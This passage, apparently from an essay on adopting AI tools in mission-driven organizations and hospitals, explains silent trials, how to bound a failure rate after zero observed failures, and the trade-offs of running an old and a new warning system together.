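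*AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, based on 15 interviews with AI specialists and leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organizations. Individuals used AI, but their organizations kept it out of critical work except in closely supervised pilots. Some of this restraint was deliberate, for example to protect the trust of the communities they served, and some came from poor data, inertia and a lack of expertise. Both look like slow adoption to an outsider, but only the deliberate restraint might be designed as protection.

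### Silent trials

An institution can make sure it learns from a delay by running a silent trial, as Duke did. Staff don't see the tool's output during the trial, so its mistakes can't mislead them, and they can't make a correct warning look like a false alarm by acting on it and preventing the harm.

The number of cases needed depends on how rare a failure the institution wants to rule out. If a tool's failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − r)^n. That chance drops to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. So after n cases with no failures, the institution can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. With 300 cases and no failures, the limit is 1%. A single failure in 300 cases would raise it to about 1.6%.

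This rule works only if the trial cases resemble the ones the tool will handle later. A trial that runs from May to July is weak evidence of how a tool will perform in the winter flu season. Someone also has to check the tool's answer in every case, because any failure that nobody notices will be counted as a success.

A trial should also count only the cases in which the failure could have happened. On the imaginary ward where 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, a hospital measuring how often its tool misses a deterioration would need 15,000 patients to get 300 useful cases. Duke's silent trial recorded 130 deteriorations in ten weeks, so it would have needed about 23 weeks to reach 300 at that rate. But only rare errors require a long trial. Large ones appear quickly, and ten weeks was enough to show that Duke's thresholds caught far fewer deteriorations than intended.

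A silent trial can't show whether nurses will answer the alerts, whether the alerts will distract them from other patients, or whether treatment will help. It also can't show how a tool affects the people who use it. In a large experiment with the older mammography software, radiologists were less likely to report a visible lesion if the software hadn't marked it. A silent trial of that software would have counted the missing mark as an error, but it wouldn't have detected the radiologist's mistake that followed.

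Silence can also harm patients, because a tool that works will sometimes identify someone in danger while the hospital hides the warning. In the original example, each month of silence means an expected three injuries that a working tool would have prevented. The hospital should therefore set an end date before the silent period starts. It could also have one doctor watch the output and step in when a patient appears to be in immediate danger, though each intervention would make the results a little harder to interpret.

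### Running old and new safeguards together

After a silent trial, an institution can show staff the new tool's output while keeping the old safeguard in place. This lowers both c and K. If the new tool misses something, the old safeguard may still catch it, and if the new tool fails altogether, staff still know how to work without it. The National Hurricane Center did this when it began using AI models in its forecasts and kept its physics-based models.

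On a ward, the main drawback is extra alerts. Suppose a ward runs two warning tools with independent errors, each with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Rule for raising an alert | Deteriorating patients caught, out of 20 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 16 | 98 |
| Either tool | 19 | 186 |
| Both tools | 13 | 10 |

Responding when either tool raises an alert catches three more patients but almost doubles the false alerts, which could lead nurses to ignore both tools. Responding only when both agree nearly eliminates false alerts but misses seven patients. A hospital could combine the rules by sending a doctor at once when both tools raise an alert and asking a nurse to check on the patient when only one does.

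Combining real tools would help less, because they often use the same vital signs and so make some of the same mistakes. A human check may not be independent of the software either, as when radiologists overlooked lesions the software had not marked.

The old safeguard also matters while an institution waits for the new one. Amtrak could defend waiting for positive train control at the Philadelphia curve, but it could not defend leaving northbound trains without the older system it already used for southbound ones. A hospital that postpones a warning tool can likewise have a nurse check the sickest patients more often until it decides.

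Running two safeguards indefinitely is expensive, so the institution should decide in advance what result would let it retire the old one. It needs evidence that the new tool reduces harm, and neither a silent trial nor parallel running provides that on its own. A hospital that can't install a tool everywhere at once can get this evidence cheaply by choosing the order of the wards at random, because the wards still waiting are then a fair comparison for those that have started. Kaiser Permanente's results would be easier to trust if its hospitals had introduced their alerts in a random order.
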